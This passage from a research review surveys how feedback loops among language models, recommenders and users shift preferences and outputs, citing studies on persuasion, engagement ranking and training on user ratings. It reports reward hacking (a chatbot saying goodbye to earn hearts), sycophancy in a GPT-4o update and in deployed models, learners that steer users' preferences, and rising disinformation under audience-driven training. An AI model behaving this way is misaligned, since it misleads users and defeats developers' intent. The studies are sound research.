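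Object classes are also a poor stand-in for values. A generator that draws more airplanes has changed its subject matter, which is different from changing what it asserts or is willing to do. Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles on four topics. When the initial preference was for sports and there was no reference data, sports rose to over 90% of the output within ten rounds, but this too was a change of subject rather than opinion.

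A shared platform may also contain text from several models, since people can paste in answers from any chatbot. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, trained two image generators partly on each other's images. Formulas again stood in for users, and one generator's users preferred warm colours while the other's preferred cool ones. Raising the curated share of the warm generator's training data from 50% to 60% improved its score with its own users as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the other generator. In a run where that share was higher, the extra curation lowered the score. More feedback therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to its own users' preferences, even when all of them are honest.

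### When changing users pays

In Wei and colleagues' dynamics, users' preferences move as a side effect of the model's outputs. It is more worrying when a learner scores better if its users change, because training might then favour whatever changes them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when this happens in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call a shift that the learner itself causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. Through such a shift, a recommender could improve its accuracy by steering its users.

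Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see which training methods exploit such an opportunity. In one, a program guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because it corrects each guess using only the current error.

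Adding an outer loop often changed the result. The outer loop trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own future task easier tended to survive and spread, even though each still learned only from its current error.

Even without an outer loop, training a learner only on immediate reward can fail to make it short-sighted. In another test, one option gives the learner half a point now but takes away a full point in the next round. A short-sighted learner should take the half point. But with a standard training method called Q-learning, the learner mostly passed it up in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous choice, so the benefit of having passed up the half point last time looked like a benefit of passing it up now.

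Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic. Over 20 trials, the version with an outer loop became accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that stronger learners are more likely to find that they can gain accuracy by changing users' interests. A possible remedy is to rotate learners among separate groups of users, so that no learner benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated recommender.

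A company runs something like an outer loop when it tries several versions of a model on live users and keeps the one with the most engagement. If the trial lasts long enough for users' preferences to change, the company may select the version that changed them most, even if no version was trained for engagement.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares two recommenders in simulation, one pursuing long-term engagement and the other maximising only immediate engagement. The simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to satisfy. The long-term recommender moved users towards such preferences and got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on the study's scale. However, its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences, against 1.99 for the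 short-term recommender.

Carroll and colleagues also trained a version with a penalty for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from where their preferences would have gone under random recommendations. Its score, judged by users' initial preferences, rose to 6.21, but it lost about 30% of the engagement. They had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement. The result is therefore evidence that long-term training produces systems that change users' preferences when doing so increases engagement, but it doesn't show how often that is true on real platforms.

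The danger that a language model will learn to change its users' preferences depends on what the developer rewards. Pretraining on posts doesn't reward the model for its later effects on users, and a reward for likes on a single reply does so very little. A reward based on how much users engage over the following months would give the model a direct incentive to change their preferences.

### Whether AI-written text changes people's minds

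These simulations assume that users' preferences move with the model. Experiments on people can test that assumption, but they cover only how a model's outputs affect its users. None of those described here then retrained the model on what the participants wrote or chose.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

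A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, had a similar result in two experiments with 2,582 people. Biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes towards the position built into the AI. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

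Conversation is more persuasive than text that people only read. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with a model for nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved their opinions 41% more than a fixed AI-written message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. Most people who see a model's public reply never talk to the model, so these results probably overstate the effect on each reader. In the writing experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a consistent bias. A slight, accidental bias would presumably move people less, although a popular reply can reach far more people.

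### How long the change lasts

Most of a model's effect on political opinions fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a follow-up with 2,782 people, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points at the follow-up. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

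The same research included a charitable-giving experiment with 2,888 people. The AI got more donations than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Some other changes have shown no sign of fading, but they were tracked for much shorter periods. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, a guided conversation with an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the increase was just as large after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects that persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people completed the follow-up. Two weeks may be too soon to see much fading in either study.

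The loop behaves very differently if the model's influence on users fades. In the made-up example, users move 5% of the way toward the model's view each round. If they also move halfway back to their original view each round, the model's bias shrinks by about 9% per round in the long run, almost as fast as if the users had never moved, and none of it becomes permanent.

It is unclear whether changes in opinion would fade as quickly on a shared platform. After the experiments, participants went back to friends, newspapers and feeds that the researchers had not altered. A model that influences much of a platform at once also changes those surroundings, so there may be less to draw people back to their earlier views.

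Repetition could matter too, since someone who uses a platform daily may see the same model's replies hundreds of times a year. Most of these experiments involved a single short session, but in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The conversations shifted their preferences about whether to talk to an AI or a person, even when they had not chosen AI support. The researchers measured this at the end of the 28 days, so how long the shift lasted is unknown.

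### Text that outlasts the opinion

A model can also change what people write without changing what they think. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Among those who used it heavily, the number of essays that took neither side was nearly 70% higher. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so people with weak opinions may have left more of the writing to it.

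Another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the meaning only slightly and in varied directions, while the models' revisions changed it much more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. A model that was supposed to fix the grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently".

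AI-written text is already common where readers expect a person's judgement. At a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average and focused less on whether a paper was clear or important.

For a model that trains on a platform's posts, these edits to users' posts may matter more than persuasion. A change in a user's opinion may fade within months, but the edited post stays online under that user's name, where a developer can collect it as human writing and even use it as reference data.

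## What have feedback loops done in recommender systems?

Recommender systems have retrained on reactions to their own choices for much longer than language models have. When a video site suggests a film, the people who watch it supply data for the next version of the recommender, which may then suggest similar films to more people. The evidence from recommenders covers the feedback and output channels, but not training on text.

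Simulations mostly find that feedback loops have large effects, while most experiments on live platforms have found small effects or none. The two kinds of study often measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Simulated users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what retraining does when people's tastes never change. The simulated platform has 100 users. Ten new items arrive each round, and each user picks one item based on how much they expect to like it and how high the recommender ranks it. The second place on the list carries 57% of the weight of the first, and the tenth carries 16%. Before choosing an item, users already know about 98% of its value to them.

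In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran unchanged for another 50. In the other, after ten startup rounds, it retrained every round on everything users had chosen so far.

To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two people have each picked 50 items and have 20 in common, the result is 20/80, or 0.25. They compared this with the same pair's result under an ideal recommender based on everyone's actual tastes.

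After a single round of training, paired users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, they became more alike than the ideal under every recommender except one that made random suggestions. This excess similarity kept growing, but users didn't get more value from what they chose. Those who got the least value had generally become the most like their partners.

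This seems to conflict with Hardt's result that retraining recovers the stable signal, since the simulated users' tastes never change. The likely explanation is missing data. Hardt's derivation uses the average watch time of every video, but each simulated user picks only one item for every ten that arrive, so the recommender learns a user's reaction to at most a tenth of the catalogue and estimates the rest from other users. If it wrongly scores two people as very similar, it shows them the same items, and their choices then seem to confirm the error. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the recommender's influence made users better off and less alike.

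*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates users whose tastes change. A user's interest in an item is a number with no upper or lower limit. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 1 gives 73%, and −1 gives 27%. For a typical item that can hook the user, each click raises the interest by a small fixed step, and each time the user ignores the item, the interest falls by the same step. Someone who starts slightly interested therefore clicks more often than not, becomes more interested, and clicks even more often.

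Jiang and colleagues proved that if a platform keeps showing a user an item, the user's interest in it eventually goes to one extreme or the other. The main condition is that interest tends to rise once high enough and to fall once low enough. In their simulation, the recommender chose five of 100 items to show at each of 5,000 steps. Under every selection method except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five.

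A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly drove those interests to extremes faster than one that had to learn them from clicks. The fastest method picked the items whose appeal would grow most quickly, and it also earned the most clicks in the long run. Rewarding a recommender for long-run engagement would therefore favor this method, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

Adding a little random noise to the accurate recommender's ranking sped up the drift, because it surfaced items that could hook the user faster. Only larger amounts slowed it down. Adding new items worked better. The platform must keep repeating at least some items if the catalogue never grows, but it can limit how often anyone sees each one if the catalogue grows fast enough. A method that always tried unseen items first almost stopped the drift when the catalogue grew with the square root of time.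 But the recommenders with perfect knowledge kept driving interests to extremes however fast the catalogue grew.

An "item" in this theory can be a category as well as a single post, so a constant supply of new posts may not be enough to protect a social platform from feedback loops. New posts about rent control appear every day, for example, but the topic is the same.

The theory also depends on whether anything limits the growth of interest. In the simplest version, each showing multiplies the user's interest by 1 + k and adds a constant. If k is above zero, interest grows exponentially. If k is −0.1 and the constant is 0.05, interest settles at 0.5. Most of a chatbot's effect on political opinions fades within months, so k may well be negative for such opinions, in which case repeated exposure would shift them by a limited amount.

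*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used five years of Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. The first six months of data set up the simulation, and later purchases were simulated. Each day, the same people bought the same number of items as in the real record. With a set probability, a shopper bought one of 20 recommended items. Otherwise, a formula chose from popular items, the shopper's own past purchases and some unfamiliar items. The simulation retrained the recommenders every month for 24 months.

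Barlacchi and colleagues compared shoppers who always followed the recommendations with shoppers who never did. The followers each spread their purchases more evenly across items. Their Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But the variety of purchases across all shoppers usually fell, by as much as 28%. Both can happen at once. For example, if one person used to buy mostly pet food and another mostly books, and both now also buy vitamins, each has a more varied basket but the baskets overlap more. Much of the individual variety came from repeat purchases of a few items that were already popular.

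The choice of algorithm could determine whether shoppers became more or less alike. One recommender, LightGCN, ended up suggesting only the 20 most popular items, and the average similarity between shoppers rose by 110%. With another, NeuMF, similarity fell by 33% and overall variety ended up roughly unchanged. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' simulation accuracy sped up the narrowing. Accuracy may do harm when people's wants grow in response to the recommendations, but not when it only matches people with what they already want.

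### What engagement ranking promotes

In 2016, Twitter began ranking its home feed with machine learning but kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old feed, which listed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. This created an unusually good opportunity to study what a real ranking system selects, which simulations can't establish. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the 1% group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The paper defined amplification so that 0% means a set of posts was equally likely to reach someone in either group, and 100% means it was twice as likely to reach someone with the ranked feed.

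"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" covers posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain the figures were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally received less amplification than moderate ones.

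Individual politicians' amplification had no detectable link with their party. Parties can still differ in total reach, because a party whose members reach different people gains more than one whose members all reach the same people.

Huszár and colleagues didn't identify what caused the gap between left and right. If nobody at Twitter intended the gap, then a system built to predict engagement can acquire a political lean by accident. They measured a single period and didn't compare successive versions of the ranking model, so their result isn't evidence of drift.

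Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment's results had partly shaped the system under study. The researchers could not isolate the unranked group from the effects of ranking, because its members still saw posts shared by people with ranked feeds. That probably made the two groups more alike, so the true effect of ranking may be larger than the measured one.

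*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter users want the posts that the platform's ranking selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated all the posts collected for them, in random order.

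The ranked posts expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would move an average post up to about the 68th percentile. Ranked posts also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users liked the ranked posts slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than the chronological ones.

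So even if retraining on engagement settled perfectly on the stable signal, it could still produce results users say they don't want, at least in politics.

Asking users directly which posts they want has a different problem. Milli and colleagues also built each user a feed of the ten posts, out of about 20, that the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other political side and posts hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A model trained on such ratings might learn to be polite to its users without becoming less hostile about their opponents.

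### How far position alone moves people

A platform's influence depends partly on how much people's behaviour changes when its algorithm does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) call this *performative power*, in a paper of that name. They define it as

P = the maximum, over the actions f that the platform could take, of the average over users u of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after action f, and dist measures how different the two are. Suppose 30% of users open the model's reply about rent control when it is at the top of a thread. When the platform moves it to tenth place, only 10% of users open it, all of whom would also have opened it at the top. If dist is 1 for a user whose behaviour changes and 0 for everyone else, this action has an effect of 0.2. The platform's performative power is at least 0.2, and higher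 if another action has a larger effect.

Performative power is the most a platform could change its users' behaviour if it tried, whereas the feedback strength b describes the effect of the model already in use.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured part of this power in *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before participants saw them, and collected tens of thousands of clicks from ordinary searches. On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its clicks by about 42% on average. The linked page was unchanged, so the change in position caused the drop. Chaney and colleagues applied a similar discount of 43% to second place, but theirs affected how simulated users weighed an item, not the click rate directly.

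Clicks and likes are a poor guide to quality unless the developer corrects for position. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that posts in X's ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 for posts in the chronological feed. Some of that gap exists because the algorithm picks posts that are already popular, but being picked probably also brings a post more likes. A developer who trained a language model on raw like counts would be training it partly on the recommender's past decisions.

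### Do ranking systems favour machine-written text?

A ranking system that scores machine-written text more highly could amplify a model's posts even when users don't prefer them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested search systems for this bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping the meaning. Neural search systems tended to rank the rewritten versions above the originals, but older keyword-matching methods did not.

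*Source Echo Chamber* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that several kinds of recommender favoured machine-written items. In a simulated feedback loop, this bias grew as those items and users' clicks on them entered the training data.

Language models can show a similar bias when they act as judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Training a model to recognise its own writing strengthened this preference. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between products, scientific papers and films using descriptions written by humans or machines. The models favoured the machine-written descriptions more often than human judges did.

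None of these studies tested a live social feed, where users' reactions might outweigh any such preference. The evidence is most relevant to platforms that use a language model to help rank posts, as X says it does with Grok.

Even a small preference could persist through retraining. If the ranking system gives machine-written posts a fixed extra amount e in every round, the settled prediction in Hardt's formula rises by e/(1 − b), where b is the feedback strength. When b is 0.9, an advantage of 0.01 grows to 0.1. Unlike an accidental bias in the first model, this preference doesn't fade, because the ranking system adds it again every round.

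### Whether the feed changes its readers

Academics and Meta researchers jointly designed the largest experiments on political attitudes, which took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some users to chronological feeds. They recruited around 40,000 volunteers, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. The users who were switched spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which drastically reduced the political news they saw. Neither change had a substantive effect on polarisation, according to Stanford Graduate School of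 Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on echo chambers with 23,377 participants. For three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in some participants' feeds. The share of content from these sources fell from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the results ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each.

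People saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but partly made up for this by reacting more often to the ones they did see. The intervention also left most of their information unchanged, since political posts made up only about 7% of what the typical American user saw on Facebook, and people also get news from friends and television.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments that Liu, Hu and colleagues ran with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they had built to resemble YouTube. They altered real YouTube recommendations to give some participants a balanced choice of videos and others a politically slanted one. The slant had limited effects on opinions about policy. The researchers included Chaney and Stewart, who had previously simulated the harm that recommenders might do.

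Studies on X have found clearer effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hostile political posts. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed, for example, contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week during the 2024 presidential campaign, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others'. The study was completed by 1,256 people.

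Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts warmed by 2.1 points relative to their control group, and those who saw more cooled by 2.5. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also reports shifts of about two points in each direction.

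The extension cut one group's exposure to hostile posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%, yet the effects were about the same size. Adding a hostile post may therefore have a larger effect than removing one, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The groups also differed in which posts changed, since the extension added hostile posts that suited the reader's politics but removed hostile posts of all kinds.

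Changing the number of hostile posts had no measurable effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a model rewarded for engagement might learn to talk about politics without necessarily learning to be hostile. The evidence is limited because the researchers observed people's reactions to existing posts and did not train a model on them.

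In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by paying American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. They shifted by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all questions about policy and current events. The shift did not extend to party loyalty or hostility between parties.

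Leaving the ranked feed had no comparable effect, and users who left it kept their views.

This is probably because the ranked feed had changed whom people followed. New users of the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of activists. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it.

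This may also explain the results from Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers removed an algorithm from people who had used it for years. Much of its influence could have remained in their lists of friends and pages. However, the comparison on X depends on the roughly 1,200 participants who began on the chronological feed. They had chosen that setting, so they may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence.

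### Why simulations and experiments disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users' choices became more alike although their tastes never changed. When Nyhan and colleagues substantially changed what real people saw, those people's attitudes stayed the same. Both results are possible if recommenders change behaviour more easily than beliefs. This is still a problem for developers who train on behaviour, because their training data can drift even if nobody changes their mind.

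Field experiments also leave most of the feedback loop unchanged. Nyhan and colleagues' participants made up about 0.01% of the 231 million monthly Facebook users in the United States, too few for their reactions to alter its ranking model noticeably. Their friends kept posting as before. Even if Facebook retrained its model during those three months, it presumably used data from everyone, so people with altered feeds and people with ordinary ones shared the same model.

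Such an experiment measures the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same, so it can't detect effects that appear only when all feeds change together. For instance, writers may learn to produce whatever the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues point out that this would change the chronological feed as well, so comparing it with the ranked feed would understate the algorithm's influence.

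Three months is also too short to tell whether small effects add up. Suppose a feed shifts attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations a month. If none of the shift fades, it reaches 0.03 after three months and 0.6, a large change, after five years. If half of the accumulated shift fades every month, it never exceeds 0.02. Nyhan and colleagues could not have ruled out a shift of 0.03 after three months, so the experiments on Facebook are consistent with both outcomes.

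Simulations can run for as many rounds as researchers like and retrain the model each time, but their users are formulas. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, users' interests became extreme because clicking made them more interested and nothing moved their interests back. Barlacchi and colleagues got opposite results for similarity by changing the algorithm. Such simulations show what effects a loop could have and under what conditions. To predict what a real platform will do, researchers would also need to know how quickly a feed changes people's tastes and how quickly those tastes recover. None of the three simulations takes those speeds from experiments on people.

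Twitter's unranked group is the closest thing to a long-running test, because its members had spent about four years without a ranked feed when Huszár and colleagues studied them. But the study recorded what members saw but not what they believed, and everyone in the group still used a platform where ranking shaped most other people's posts. Only a platform could run a cleaner test, which would give separate communities their own recommenders and retrain each one only on its own community's reactions.

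Even that test would leave out a language model's ability to generate content. A language model trained on the same reactions can write an angry post itself, while a recommender can only promote one that somebody has already written.

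## What does a language model learn when users' reactions train it?

The way a developer trains a language model on users' reactions affects how likely the model is to write an angry post. The evidence comes from company reports, simulated audiences and studies of what people approve of. It covers feedback and outputs, mostly in private chats, and much of it covers only one round of training.

### From a reaction to a training signal

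Suppose the platform's model drafts a blunt reply and a careful one to the question about rent control, and most users who see both prefer the blunt one. The simplest way to train on that preference is *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the developer discards the careful reply and fine-tunes the model on the blunt one. This makes everything in the blunt reply more likely, including any mistakes that users overlooked.

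Users never react to most of the replies a model could write, so many developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict their reactions. It gives each reply a score, r. The standard version assumes that users choose between two replies by the Luce rule, as in Ferbach and colleagues' model. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices users made.

In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the original model, because a reward model is less reliable on replies unlike those it was trained on.

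A language model can serve users badly even while its reward scores keep rising. The reward model may wrongly predict what users like, for example by scoring long replies highly because the good replies in its data happened to be long. It may also correctly predict that users will like something that is bad for them. More ratings can correct wrong predictions, but they don't help when users approve of something harmful.

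### Hearts for Meta's chatbot

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can leave on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart, and then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

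Each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that had no reward for hearts, the one with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts and the one with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain means about 13 hearts per 10,000 replies instead of 10. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores fell too.

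The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training raised the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. In some conversations, the most heavily trained version said goodbye at every turn. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure.

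The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to one. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

Hearts had looked like a sensible signal beforehand because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, and hearts generally went together with helpfulness. But training a model to earn hearts can weaken these links, because the model may learn to earn them in ways that have little to do with helping.

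Meta's public statements leave open whether its users' ratings train its models, but in this test they did.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

A similar signal contributed to a larger failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model was much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

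OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account isolates how much the ratings contributed.

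Before the release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. Its trials with users typically count thumbs ratings among their measures, so the last check before release partly used the same signal that the model had trained on, and a model that had learned to please its raters would be expected to pass.

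OpenAI monitored the release for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

This is close to value drift, because OpenAI's published specification for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The episode shows that users' reactions can contribute to an unwanted change. However, it covers only one update, which OpenAI withdrew within days, so we can't tell from it what would happen if a developer kept retraining on such reactions.

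### What people approve of

Sycophancy was common beyond that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 deployed models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models on average told 51% of them that they were not at fault.

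Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than the others did. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would favour sycophancy, although the study doesn't establish that ratings caused the sycophancy in the 11 models.

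*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Some conversations could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or writing messages for the user to send to a partner. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

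Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more approval than average, but users whose judgements or actions the AI had distorted gave much less and often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore discourage harm that users notice during the conversation while rewarding harm that they don't.

Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, each type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings can't show how the same user would have rated a different answer. Potentially distorting conversations became more common in the rated sample during the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

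### Competing for a simulated audience

On a social platform, a model's posts also compete with other posts for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to remain truthful.

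For each training item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou tried both rejection fine-tuning on the majority's choice and a method they call *text feedback*, which also trained the model to predict the 20 people's comments. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked the messages for faults, such as claims the source article did not support.

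On social media, Qwen trained with text feedback beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, an *excess win rate* of 7.5 points over an even split. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024). El and Zou's headline figure for social media, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is based on this Qwen result alone. Llama also became more popular, with an excess win rate of 2.4 points, but its disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

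| Fault | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after | Average change, first audience | Average change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +29% | +18% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +25% | 0% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% | +22% | −6% |
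| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% | +71% | +9% |

The Qwen and Llama columns give the share of messages with each fault before and after training with text feedback for the first audience. The averages cover both models and both training methods. For the second audience, El and Zou replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income.

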